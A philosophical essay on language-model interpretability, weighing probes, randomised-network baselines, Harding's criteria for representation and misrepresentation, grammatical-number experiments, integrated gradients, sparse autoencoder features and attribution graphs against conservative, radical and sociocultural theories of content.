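In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, feature-attribution methods and sparse autoencoders can give plausible results on networks with random weights.

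They propose to compare each result with what the same method finds in randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies and k is the number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network, the estimated p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies of the network, p is about 0.048 if the trained network outperforms them all. If even one copy matches it, p rises to about 0.095, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

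Méloux and colleagues first tested probes for whether a film review was positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences and the average activation vector at each layer of BERT. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but none differed significantly from those on the 20 randomised copies, although the later layers came closer to a significant difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers still gave significant results. The comparison removed many but not all of the positive findings. The final layers of another model also passed a version of the test for the locations of places.

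A random network can give such results because it scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. A review that contains "dreadful" produces different activations from one that contains "delightful", and the probe can learn which activations go with which label. The covariation is real, as it is in tree rings, but it would be a mistake to credit it to training.

Hewitt and Liang had found something similar in 2019. They passed ELMo's trained word vectors through untrained layers, and a linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. But the probe on the untrained layers had a selectivity of 20.6 points rather than 31.4, which suggests that it relied more on recognising individual words.

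For a conservative who bases content on function, an untrained network's states have no content, however well a probe performs on them. Nothing has selected the network's weights for carrying information, so its states don't have that function. If a probe performs better on a trained network than on untrained copies, that is evidence that training made a difference, but it doesn't show that training favoured the probed state *because* it carried the information. The state may still be a by-product. A radical would deny content to both networks' states, whatever the comparison showed.

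### Harding's three tests

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as the number of the subject:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent the property for some input.

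Harding doesn't offer these as a complete theory of representation. They are meant to be building blocks that defenders of different theories can adapt.

A probe meets the first criterion if its average error on new inputs falls below some threshold. Harding points out that a single activation vector carries information only as part of a larger pattern. If a model produced the same vector for every input, learning that vector would tell us nothing about the subject. For a particular vector, Harding measures how certain the probe's answer is instead of its average error. Because an answer can be certain but wrong, this measure allows for error, unlike Dretske's notion of indication.

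Testing for use requires an intervention. We know every calculation that the later layers perform, but not how those calculations treat information about number. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. The intervention has to make the predictions of every plausible probe for number less certain, while barely changing the predictions of probes for other properties. If it does, and the model's output gets worse in the way we'd expect, the model was using the information. In practice, researchers can only check a sample of probes and a limited list of properties.

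The intervention must change the model's output in the expected way. Suppose that after "The man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention changes these to 50% each, the model has lost information about number. If it instead makes the model choose "was" 99% of the time, the intervention has changed the tense, and the result doesn't show whether the model was using number.

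One common way to erase information is to remove the part of the vector that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

The researcher then trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes no longer succeed. Lasri and colleagues used this method in the experiment on subject–verb agreement described earlier. Harding notes that a non-linear probe may still recover the property, and that the erased directions may also have carried other information. If erasing number also scrambled the model's record of which words belong together, that might have caused the wrong verb, rather than the loss of number.

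To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes cases where the model fails and pushes the activation vector towards the *correct* label, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves in the expected way, Harding says that the original vector misrepresented the property. In an invented example, a model gives "is" a probability of 80% after "The keys to the cabinet", and the probe classifies the vector as "singular". The researcher shifts the vector until the probe classifies it as "plural", and the probability of "are" rises to 85%. This result would meet Harding's test for misrepresentation.

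### What interventions on number have found

Two recent studies suggest that models use grammatical number in a fairly simple way. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) searched six language models for the smallest part of the activations that was necessary and sufficient for choosing a singular or plural verb. In each model, this was a single direction. Removing it made agreement worse, and reversing it made the models favor verbs of the other number, even in longer passages of generated text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) used sparse autoencoders on a small model, Pythia-70m. Removing features for "plural" from the subject noun made the model produce singular verbs, and results were similar on two larger models.

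Only some of the features that marked plural nouns in the small model affected the verb. Number could be decoded from the others, but the model didn't use them to choose the verb.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that researchers often conclude too quickly that a model uses the information that can be decoded from it, or that finding a component affects behaviour is enough to know what the component does. Later parts of a model can partly compensate for the loss of an earlier part, so the size of the effect also depends on how the rest of the model responds.

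The second warning applies to grammatical number. A direction that changes the verb could carry the information that the subject is plural, or it could just make the model produce a plural verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov label separate features for "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". Only the first two seem capable of being true or false. A researcher could try to use pronouns to distinguish the two kinds of feature. If changing a feature also makes the model later refer to the keys as "it" rather than "they", "the subject is plural" is a better description than "write 'are'". If only the verb changes, "write 'are'" seems more accurate.

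### The agreement experiment of 2018

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, combined a probe with a correction several years before Harding set out the three criteria. They studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. It had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb several words after the subject. It chose correctly in 78.1% of ordinary sentences and 70.7% of nonsense versions, where random words of the same grammatical type replaced the originals, so meaning couldn't help the model choose the verb.

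The probes' training set contained 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. On average, a probe on the model's second-layer hidden activations was right 90% of the time when the model chose the correct verb, but only 62% of the time when the model chose the wrong one.

They then looked at sentences with an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that has the opposite number from the subject. "Cabinet" is an attractor in "The keys to the cabinet". The attractor only slightly reduced the probes' accuracy when the model went on to choose the correct verb, but accuracy fell below 50% after the attractor when the model went on to choose the wrong one.

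The probe's score below 50% at that point looks more like a switch to the wrong noun than the loss of number information that Giulianelli and colleagues infer. With two possible answers, a score below 50% means that the probe was wrong more often than right, so reversing its answers would give a score above 50%. The attractor had the opposite number from the subject, so the wrong answers matched the attractor. The test sets were small, so the low score may partly be chance.

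The problem also began earlier. In the sentences that the model later got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened just after the subject. They took a step of gradient descent, but changed the activations instead of the weights:

h ← h − η ∂L/∂h

Here L is the probe's error relative to the correct label, and they set η to 0.5. The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the ordinary sentences, a third fewer errors, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones.

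This is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, and Harding treats it as an approximation. But Giulianelli and colleagues used only one probe for each set of activations they changed. They checked that the intervention had little effect on the model's general ability to predict text, but didn't check separately for effects on other properties such as sentence structure. The experiment is good evidence that the model used what the probes detected, and weaker evidence that the probes detected only grammatical number.

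### The subject or the nearest noun?

In the earlier failed case, a probe outputs "singular" after "The keys to the cabinet". The activation pattern may misrepresent the number of the subject, "keys", or correctly register the number of the nearest noun, "cabinet".

The invented figures from earlier fit both. The probe was wrong about 25 singular subjects and 25 plural ones. Suppose these were exactly the 50 phrases in which the nearest noun differed in number from the subject. The probe's answers would then carry 0.71 bits of information about the subject's number, but a full bit about the nearest noun's. A researcher who looked only at the probe's accuracy on subjects could mistake a detector of the nearest noun's number for a detector of the subject's.

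She can improve the test by using only phrases in which the two nouns differ in number. If the pattern follows the subject, a probe trained on ordinary phrases should score close to 100%. If it follows the nearest noun, the probe should score close to zero. Giulianelli and colleagues found a mixed result that fits neither description perfectly. Their model's activations usually followed the subject, and followed the nearest noun mainly when the model failed.

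*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) provides further evidence against a simple nearest-noun detector. It measured how much attractors raise the probability that language models assign to an ungrammatical verb. The effect was strong for singular subjects with plural attractors, as in "The slogan on the posters were", but much weaker for plural subjects with singular attractors, the pattern in "The keys to the cabinet is". A state that registered only the nearest noun should be equally misleading in both cases.

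The way models encode number may explain the difference. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that features for "singular" had less effect on the verb than features for "plural". They suggest that the model marks plurals and treats the absence of a mark as singular. If so, only a plural attractor adds a mark that could cause an error. The failed case also becomes harder to interpret, because the pattern that looks "singular" may just lack a plural mark. A conservative could still call this a misrepresentation, just as a fire alarm's silence can wrongly indicate that there is no fire, but only if the later layers treat the missing mark as a sign of a singular subject.

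The mistake might also come from the probe. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes for sentence structure do worse when the noun next to the verb has the same number as the subject. If a probe's output is "singular" but the model gives "are" a high probability as the next word, the researcher should suspect the probe first.

Harding's test can help decide whether the activations represent the number of the subject or of the nearest noun. The researcher would have to alter the activations so that probes for the subject's number change their answer while probes for the nearest noun's number don't. If the model's verb agreement then improves, the model was using the subject's number. If the researcher can't change one answer without the other, Harding allows that it may be genuinely indeterminate which number the activations represent.

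Even a clear result depends on the choice of task, because the test counts an output as better or worse relative to that task. Harding openly stipulates the task instead of deriving it from the model's history. Changing "is" to "are" improves the output if the task is to make verbs agree with their subjects, but the same change makes it worse if the task is to make them agree with the nearest noun.

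The conservative needs the pattern's function to settle which task matters. As argued earlier, phrases whose two nouns differ in number could give the pattern the function of carrying the subject's number, provided they helped shape the weights. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) cites indirect evidence that they do. Models are less accurate on sentences with such phrases, perhaps because they rely on surface patterns, and take longer to reach their best performance. This suggests that training continues to improve agreement with the subject after the easier cases have stopped improving, but it doesn't show that training does so by changing the pattern the probe detects.

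A researcher could test this more directly by training two copies of a model, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without sentences in which the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. If only the first copy develops a pattern that follows the subject when the nouns differ, we would have good reason to think that those sentences explain why it does so. On a teleosemantic theory, if the pattern then took its "singular" form after "The keys to the cabinet", it would be misrepresenting the subject rather than correctly representing "cabinet".

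Training history matters less under the sociocultural standard. The model's "is" breaks a norm of English whatever caused it, but the activation pattern is wrong only if people have adopted it as a sign. Once researchers agree on what question the probe's output answers, the norms of English determine which answer is correct. If they treat the output as stating the subject's number, "singular" is false, but it would be true if they had agreed to treat it as stating the nearest noun's number.

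A radical would still deny that the probe or the correction reveals a false statement inside the model.

### Who supplies the labels?

A probe needs a correct answer for every training example, and for grammatical number the answers come from people who speak the language. Hewitt and Liang took their part-of-speech labels from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with grammatical annotations. Giulianelli and colleagues used sentences mostly from Wikipedia and labelled each set of activations with the number of the sentence's main verb, so their labels depended on what the writers had written.

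People don't always write what the norms of English require. If a Wikipedia editor wrote "The keys to the cabinet is", a label based on the verb would be "singular", although the subject is plural. The norms also vary. Many British writers accept "The team are winning", while American writers usually prefer "is". If one researcher labels "team" as singular because of its form and another labels it by the verb, they could train different probes on the same activations.

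One could take this as support for the sociocultural standard. Harding's test for misrepresentation requires a true label, and without English speakers there would be no true label for the grammatical number of "keys". The standard for judging the activation pattern wrong would then come from English speakers' practice.

But the labels aren't enough to support this argument's conclusion about content. A biologist who records from a frog's visual system also has to label her trials "fly" or "pellet", but her English labels don't explain how the frog's cells could be wrong about flies. Likewise, the human origin of grammatical number doesn't settle whether the pattern is about number because of training or because of people's conventions.

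Changing the labels also leaves the model unchanged. If the researcher relabelled every phrase by its nearest noun, she would get a different probe, but the activations and the model's verbs would be the same. A conservative may conclude that the labels reveal only what she was looking for. A defender of the sociocultural standard can reply that a thermometer's mercury is also unaffected when its scale slips. This is a good reply if researchers have adopted the probe as an instrument. But most probing experiments are meant to find out something that was already true of the model before anyone trained a probe, not to establish an instrument.

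With sparse autoencoders, the labels come after the features are learned, but someone still has to decide what each feature means. Solinsky and Pakhomov, who are unusually explicit about this, hold that features get their meaning from their place in the causal chain between prompt and output. They connect this to ordinary meaning by pointing out that a person who knows English can read both the prompt and the output. They also note that one could build a model that turned gibberish into gibberish.

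Suppose such a model were trained on strings of meaningless symbols with the same statistical structure as English, including a rule that worked like agreement. A feature in it might have the same causal role as the plural feature in an ordinary model. A conservative could say that the feature represents which class of symbol came earlier, since training favoured it for carrying that information. Under the sociocultural standard, it would represent nothing until someone used the symbols or adopted the feature as a sign. The two standards would still conflict even though the human labels no longer came from an existing language, so we can't use the labels in ordinary probing to decide between them.

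The table shows what the evidence from the number example would establish under each standard. The entries are inferred from the positions described earlier, because none of the probing studies discussed here assesses its results by these standards.

| Evidence or claim | Conservative standard | Radical standard | Sociocultural standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the subject's number in new phrases | Accepts it as evidence of information; adds a need for function or exploited structure | Accepts it as covariation; rejects it as evidence of content | Accepts it as covariation; adds a need for a public convention |
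| The probe is selective and does better than on untrained networks | Accepts it as evidence that training made a difference; adds a need to show why the state persisted | Accepts it as a better-supported covariation | Accepts it as a reason to trust the probe if people use it as an instrument |
| Erasing number disrupts agreement | Accepts it as evidence of use; adds the question of what training favoured | Accepts it as a causal result | Accepts it as a causal result; judges the verb by the norms of English |
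| Correcting the state changes "is" to "are" | Accepts it as evidence of misrepresentation if the state's function is to carry the subject's number | Accepts that the state may have failed in its function; rejects the step to falsehood | Accepts that the original verb was wrong; adds that the state was wrong only if people had adopted it as a sign of the subject's number |
| "The state is false about the subject" | Accepts it if function or exploited structure fixes this content | Rejects it unless suitable practices are in place | Accepts it if a public convention fixes this content |

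## What does a feature-attribution score show under each standard?

Researchers use feature attribution to measure how much an input token or internal feature contributed to a particular output of a language model. A probe can't measure this, though it can show that the model's activations carry information about grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher might ask how much of the model's preference for "are" came from the word "keys" (an input token) or from a certain direction in the activations (an internal feature). She usually reports the score with a name for that token or feature, and the two enactivist standards differ on what the name should be.

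### Dividing an output among its inputs

One widely used method is integrated gradients, the subject of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It compares a model's output F at an input x with its output at a baseline x′, which is supposed to carry no information. For an image the baseline could be a black picture, and for text it could be a vector of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and measures along the way how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Part i receives

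IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The shares always add up to the whole change in the output, a property known as completeness:

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Take F = x₁ × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3). The points on the line are (2α, 3α). The sensitivity of F to x₁ is x₂, or 3α, and its sensitivity to x₂ is x₁, or 2α. Therefore

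- IG₁ = 2 × ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 2 × 1.5 = 3
- IG₂ = 3 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 3 × 1 = 3

and the total is 6, which is F(2, 3) − F(0, 0). F could be the area of a rectangle or the price of two tickets at three euros each. The calculation is the same, and it mentions nothing that x₁ or x₂ is about.

Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero lowers the output by 6, so a score of 3 for x₁ also doesn't measure how far the output would fall without it. The scores divide a joint effect, and the division depends on the path and the baseline. If x₁ rises to 2 while x₂ is still zero, and x₂ rises next, x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives 6. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), every such path satisfies the method's main axioms, including completeness, with the possible exception of symmetry, which concerns equal treatment of inputs that play the same role. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations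 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that the method is unique, and offers four new sets of conditions that only this method satisfies. If the baseline is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 3.

Each token enters a language model as a vector, so a researcher can add up the shares of the vector's entries to get one score per token. Suppose, with invented figures, that F measures how strongly the model's output favours "are" over "is", and that "keys" scores 2.4, "cabinet" scores −0.9 and the other words total 0.1. "Keys" pushed the model towards "are" and "cabinet" pushed it away. The scores don't show whether "keys" had this effect because it is plural or because "keys" and "are" often occur together.

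Token scores can't show what an internal state represents, either. Integrated gradients depends only on the function a network computes, not on how the network computes it. Two models that gave the same output for every input would have the same token scores, even if only one had a direction for grammatical number. To attribute a share of the output to a direction, a researcher has to use the strengths of internal features as the inputs in the formula, so she needs a list of those features.

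### How a sparse autoencoder produces a named feature

Many researchers get that list from a sparse autoencoder. A language model may store more features than its vectors have entries by letting their directions overlap, so the autoencoder's dictionary is much longer than the vectors it rebuilds. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The usual procedure is this:

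1. Run the language model on a large amount of text, in their case 500 million tokens, and collect the activation vector h at one layer.
2. Pass h through an encoder, z = f(Wh + c), which produces a long list of strengths, most of them zero.
3. Rebuild the vector from those strengths as ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction.
4. Adjust W, c, b and the directions to reduce |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

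The first term in step 4 penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and some newer versions replace it with a cap on how many can be active. For Gemma-2-2B, the finished dictionary had 73,728 directions.

The penalty affects which features emerge. Suppose a language model marks plurals along one direction and subjects along a perpendicular one, and the two often occur together with strengths 3 and 4. Two separate features would add 3 + 4 = 7 to the penalty. A single "plural subject" feature pointing between them could rebuild the same vector and add only 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Training may therefore favour the combined feature even if the model's later layers use the two directions separately.

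To label each feature, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 text sequences on which it was most active and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write a short description of what they had in common, such as "sentiment terms". A second instance of GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 sequences, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The label's score is the proportion of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5. This procedure tests covariation, because it measures whether the description helps someone predict when the feature is active.

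### From features to an output

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce an output. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. The method uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate a model's MLPs instead of rebuilding its activations. For a given prompt, the researcher records which features are active and draws an arrow wherever one feature contributes directly to another or to the output. An arrow's weight is roughly the first feature's strength multiplied by the strength of the connection, so a feature of strength 2 with a connection of 0.6 contributes 1.2. The researcher then removes unimportant arrows and tests the rest by changing features and observing the effects.

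In the best-known example, the prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained features related to Texas and features labelled "say a capital", which together led to "Austin". Researchers had grouped related features by hand into "supernodes". They reported that they could interpret the graphs for only about 35% of prompts. The graphs also included large error terms for what the transcoders did not reproduce, and left out how attention selects which information to move.

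### Contribution and meaning

Suppose such a graph for "The keys to the cabinet" contains feature 4,127, labelled "plural". A researcher could make two claims about it:

- Feature 4,127 contributed 1.2 to the model's preference for "are".
- Feature 4,127 means "plural".

She can test the causal claim without using the label. She weakens the feature, works out from the graph how much the preference for "are" should fall, and checks whether it falls by that much. The expected fall need not equal the score, as the product x₁ × x₂ shows. If the preference falls as expected, conservatives and radicals can both accept the claim, just as they can both accept the results of erasing number. Hutto and Myin don't discuss attribution, but their view doesn't require them to deny that one state contributed more than another.

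The two standards still differ on whether the feature means "plural", as they did for probes. The score can't settle the question, because it would be just as high if the feature misrepresented the input. If the model wrongly continues a plural subject with "is", a feature labelled "singular" may have a large positive score for "is", and that score is as correct as it would be after "The key".

Sparse autoencoders create a further difficulty for the conservative. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that the features are learned approximations of a language model, not parts of it. The autoencoder computes the strength of feature 4,127, and its training favoured whatever helped to reconstruct activations. If training confers functions, the strength has the function of carrying information about h. To show that something in the language model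 is about the subject's number, the conservative would need evidence that the language model's own training favoured the pattern in h that the feature picks out.

A researcher who labels a feature "plural" might be stating its natural content. Her label is then a hypothesis about the model, and if it is correct, the feature can misrepresent its input. Or she might mean that the feature helps to produce sentences that English speakers judge by their rules for plurals. The feature is then like the refund button on a shop till, which counts as the refund button because of what shopkeepers and customers do, and which isn't false when someone presses it by accident. A label may also only save readers from looking through 15 texts and a list of effects, in which case a number such as "4,127" would be equally accurate but much less convenient. A radical could accept either of the last two kinds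 of label.

The usual scoring procedure tests whether a description predicts a feature's activity, so it supports only the most modest reading. A researcher who wants to place the feature within a human practice would also have to show that it affects outputs that people judge by the relevant rule. The claim about natural content also needs evidence about the language model's training.

### How well do labels and features hold up?

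A label can score well even if its feature is often inactive when the label applies. Suppose a feature is active on only half of all passages about watermelons, and the 50 sequences that activate it all mention watermelons. Hardly any of the 50 random sequences that don't activate it will mention them, so the label "watermelon" would score close to 100%.

Tian and colleagues tested for such gaps by giving GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples that activated a feature, without any description, and asking it to write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the proportion of these texts that activate it. In an autoencoder with about a million features, they examined 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The failures didn't come from badly written texts, since human judges rated 79% of a sample of texts that had failed to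 activate a feature as indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% for texts that had activated it.

About 94% of the well-labelled features scored above 0.5. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples, leaving 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. They also found that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get larger.

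A "maths" feature may stay inactive on an algebra problem even though the language model registered that the problem was mathematical. The autoencoder's sparsity penalty favours activating one "algebra" feature over activating "algebra" and "maths" together, so the autoencoder may record the mathematical content under "algebra" alone. Researchers call this feature absorption. A conservative might want to say that the inactive "maths" feature misrepresents the problem, but if absorption explains the inactivity, it would not be evidence of an error in the language model.

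Korznikov and colleagues questioned the features themselves. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at random values, much as Méloux and colleagues compared trained networks with randomised ones. In one version, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. Its labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders. It also scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a causal test in which researchers replace some features at "Paris" with those at "Tokyo" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

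This doesn't show that ordinary features are random. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, so these directions could still learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, scores on the causal test fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general. Still, the tests don't distinguish a direction that the language model uses as a unit from one that merely started nearby. The causal claims still hold, because changing a nearly arbitrary direction does change the output, but claims about what a particular unit means lose much of their support.

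Chance also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in random starting weights. With 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across training runs. They conclude that a set of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. This conclusion fits the modest reading of labels.

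Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less discouraging explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that recur across autoencoders carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The other features have little effect individually, but they reflect low-dimensional spaces that do recur. Each autoencoder divides these spaces up differently. A conservative could therefore ascribe content to the whole space instead of to any one direction in it.

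Attribution scores, however, depend on which directions an autoencoder uses as features. Suppose part of an activation is (3, 4) and the output is the sum of its two entries. With the original axes, the contributions are 3 and 4. If another autoencoder uses one axis along (3, 4) and another perpendicular to it, the contributions are 7 and 0. The total is still 7, but the number of contributing features drops from two to one.

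Better tests would help, but nobody has an independent list of a language model's true features to check the results against. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used artificial activations whose features were known in advance. This method could not check automatic labelling, because artificial features have no meaning in ordinary language to compare a label with. Autoencoders scored lower on two other standard tests the longer they trained.

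### Features that perform an operation

Some features may have no topic for a label to name. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which help the model carry out an operation on whatever the prompt contains. "Functions" in the title means such operations, not biological functions. One task used strings of arbitrary words. For example, after "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged", some other words, and then "attorney impair georgia all berry", the model had to continue with "enlarged".

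Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many different contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Few features had the same kind of effect every time. The effects of value-like features more often followed a limited number of patterns, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. Copying should produce scattered effects, because the word to copy changes from prompt to prompt. The comparison has a weakness, since they used different methods to find the two kinds of feature. In one autoencoder they identified 2,828 value-like features but only five for the copying task.

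A feature that helps with copying may contribute a lot to the output "enlarged" on one prompt and nothing on the next. The causal claim holds for the first prompt, but labelling the feature "enlarged" would be a mistake. A conservative could treat the feature as a command to copy, which the model satisfies by producing the right word, or could say it has no content, like a gear. So even for conservatives, a large and well-tested contribution doesn't establish that a feature describes anything.

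### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by researchers at Anthropic in July 2026, describes a way to name directions by their effects rather than by the texts that activate them. The researchers measured how small changes to a model's activations at one layer affect its final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts and translated it into effects on the model's vocabulary, which gave them one direction for each token. The "spider" direction is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later.

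They use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activations built from a few of these directions. They argue that it works like the global workspace that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access in people. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on that comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The experiments are direct evidence about what the directions mean, whether or not the comparison holds.

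One experiment suggests that the "spider" direction does more than make the model say "spider", though "say 'spider'" would be a cautious label given how the direction gets its name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model answered "6", although neither animal was named in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swaps also took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the "spider" direction probably wasn't just carrying the answer "8".

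For a conservative, this is good evidence that the model uses the direction as information about which animal is in question. Harding's test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake the model has made and corrects it. Gurnee and colleagues instead inserted the wrong animal and found that the answer changed to match, so their result isn't yet a case of misrepresentation in Harding's sense.

The results on grammar are closer to the example of number. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to predict the next word of a passage in the past tense, it kept to that tense, but "past" never appeared among the top words in the J-space. When they asked the model when the events took place, "past" did appear. They conclude that the property is "represented and in use under both questions", and that the question affects only whether its name enters the J-space. The model's predictions show that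 it was using the tense. Calling the tense "represented" claims more than that, unless the word just means "in use". By the same reasoning, a model could use the number of "keys" without being ready to say "plural".

An intervention can affect one kind of processing without affecting the other. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. The model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. A conservative could say that one internal state had become false while another stayed true. A radical could accept the same causal explanation and say that only the answer about the author was wrong.

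A radical might find the division attractive because it also resembles Hutto and Myin's distinction between basic cognition and cognition that involves language. But being ready to say "French" isn't yet claiming that a passage is in French. Under the sociocultural standard, researchers would first have to adopt the method as an instrument, which would be easy because the tokens are already public words.

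### Categories chosen in advance

Pafla and colleagues use enactivist ideas to criticise explanations of this kind. To understand a large network, researchers have to divide it into parts, relate the parts to one another and name them. Pafla and colleagues call these human contributions "ontological scaffolds". They borrow the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's warning that people can impose their own categories on a system, then find those categories in it and mistake them for a discovery. Their main example is the hand-made supernodes. They raise a similar worry about causal models, which assume that people have already agreed on the relevant variables.

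The J-space is an example of this danger, although Pafla and colleagues don't discuss it. The basic method can find only concepts named by a single token. Swapping number words such as "three" and "four" often failed to change the model's answers as expected. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may handle them in a way that doesn't match the number tokens. The J-space also accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, so most of what the model computes with has no name in this vocabulary.

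Pafla and colleagues propose that a system is explainable when people can act on it and check what happens. They imagine a clinic that quickly sends a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist if the patient's score reaches 2. An abnormal heart trace adds 1, a raised level of the protein troponin adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause unrelated to the heart subtracts 1. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace scores 1.5, and a raised troponin result brings the score to 2.5. Integrated gradients would give each factor its own points, whichever path it integrates along, because the score is a simple sum. The staff already use these categories and can see what changing one does. A chatbot that replaced the score could give fluent reasons without specifying what would change its recommendation.

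This is a good argument about what patients and clinicians need, but it doesn't show that activations lack content. Pafla and colleagues do use the hard problem of content to argue against the idea that people or robots represent possible actions internally. But their conclusion about language models concerns explanations, not content, so both conservatives and radicals could accept it.

Interpretability researchers can reply that they choose the categories but not the results. A feature labelled "watermelon" should respond to new texts about watermelons, but Tian and colleagues found well-labelled features that failed such tests. The comparison with random directions also exposed a weakness in the field's methods. These results would be hard to explain if researchers only found what they had put in. Pafla and colleagues accept that simplified models of a network can be valuable for analysis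 and debugging, and object mainly to presenting them as explanations for everyday users.

The reply works better for rejecting labels than for finding the right ones. Tian and colleagues relied on a language model and human judges to decide which texts were similar, so a feature that follows a distinction people have no word for would look unreliable. This matters less for grammatical number, because the speakers who supplied the category also wrote the model's training text. But even if a feature like the earlier mixture of latitude, climate and travel writing contributed heavily to the model's answers about Quito, that wouldn't show that "latitude" was the right label.

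## Can interpretability research do without either standard?

A researcher who can find a direction for "plural", predict its effect on the verb and turn that effect on or off may see no need for a theory of content. For her, "represents" could just be a convenient summary of her measurements. Philosophers have defended a similar position about the brain, and interpretability researchers already have methods that suit it. The position is hardest to defend when researchers say that a model believes something or is lying, because those claims seem inherently about truth.

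### Content as a gloss

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan denies that any special relation connects a mental state with what it is about. She holds that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. In her view, researchers attribute content for practical reasons, and the attribution is a "gloss", an informal description of something the theory itself describes in other terms.

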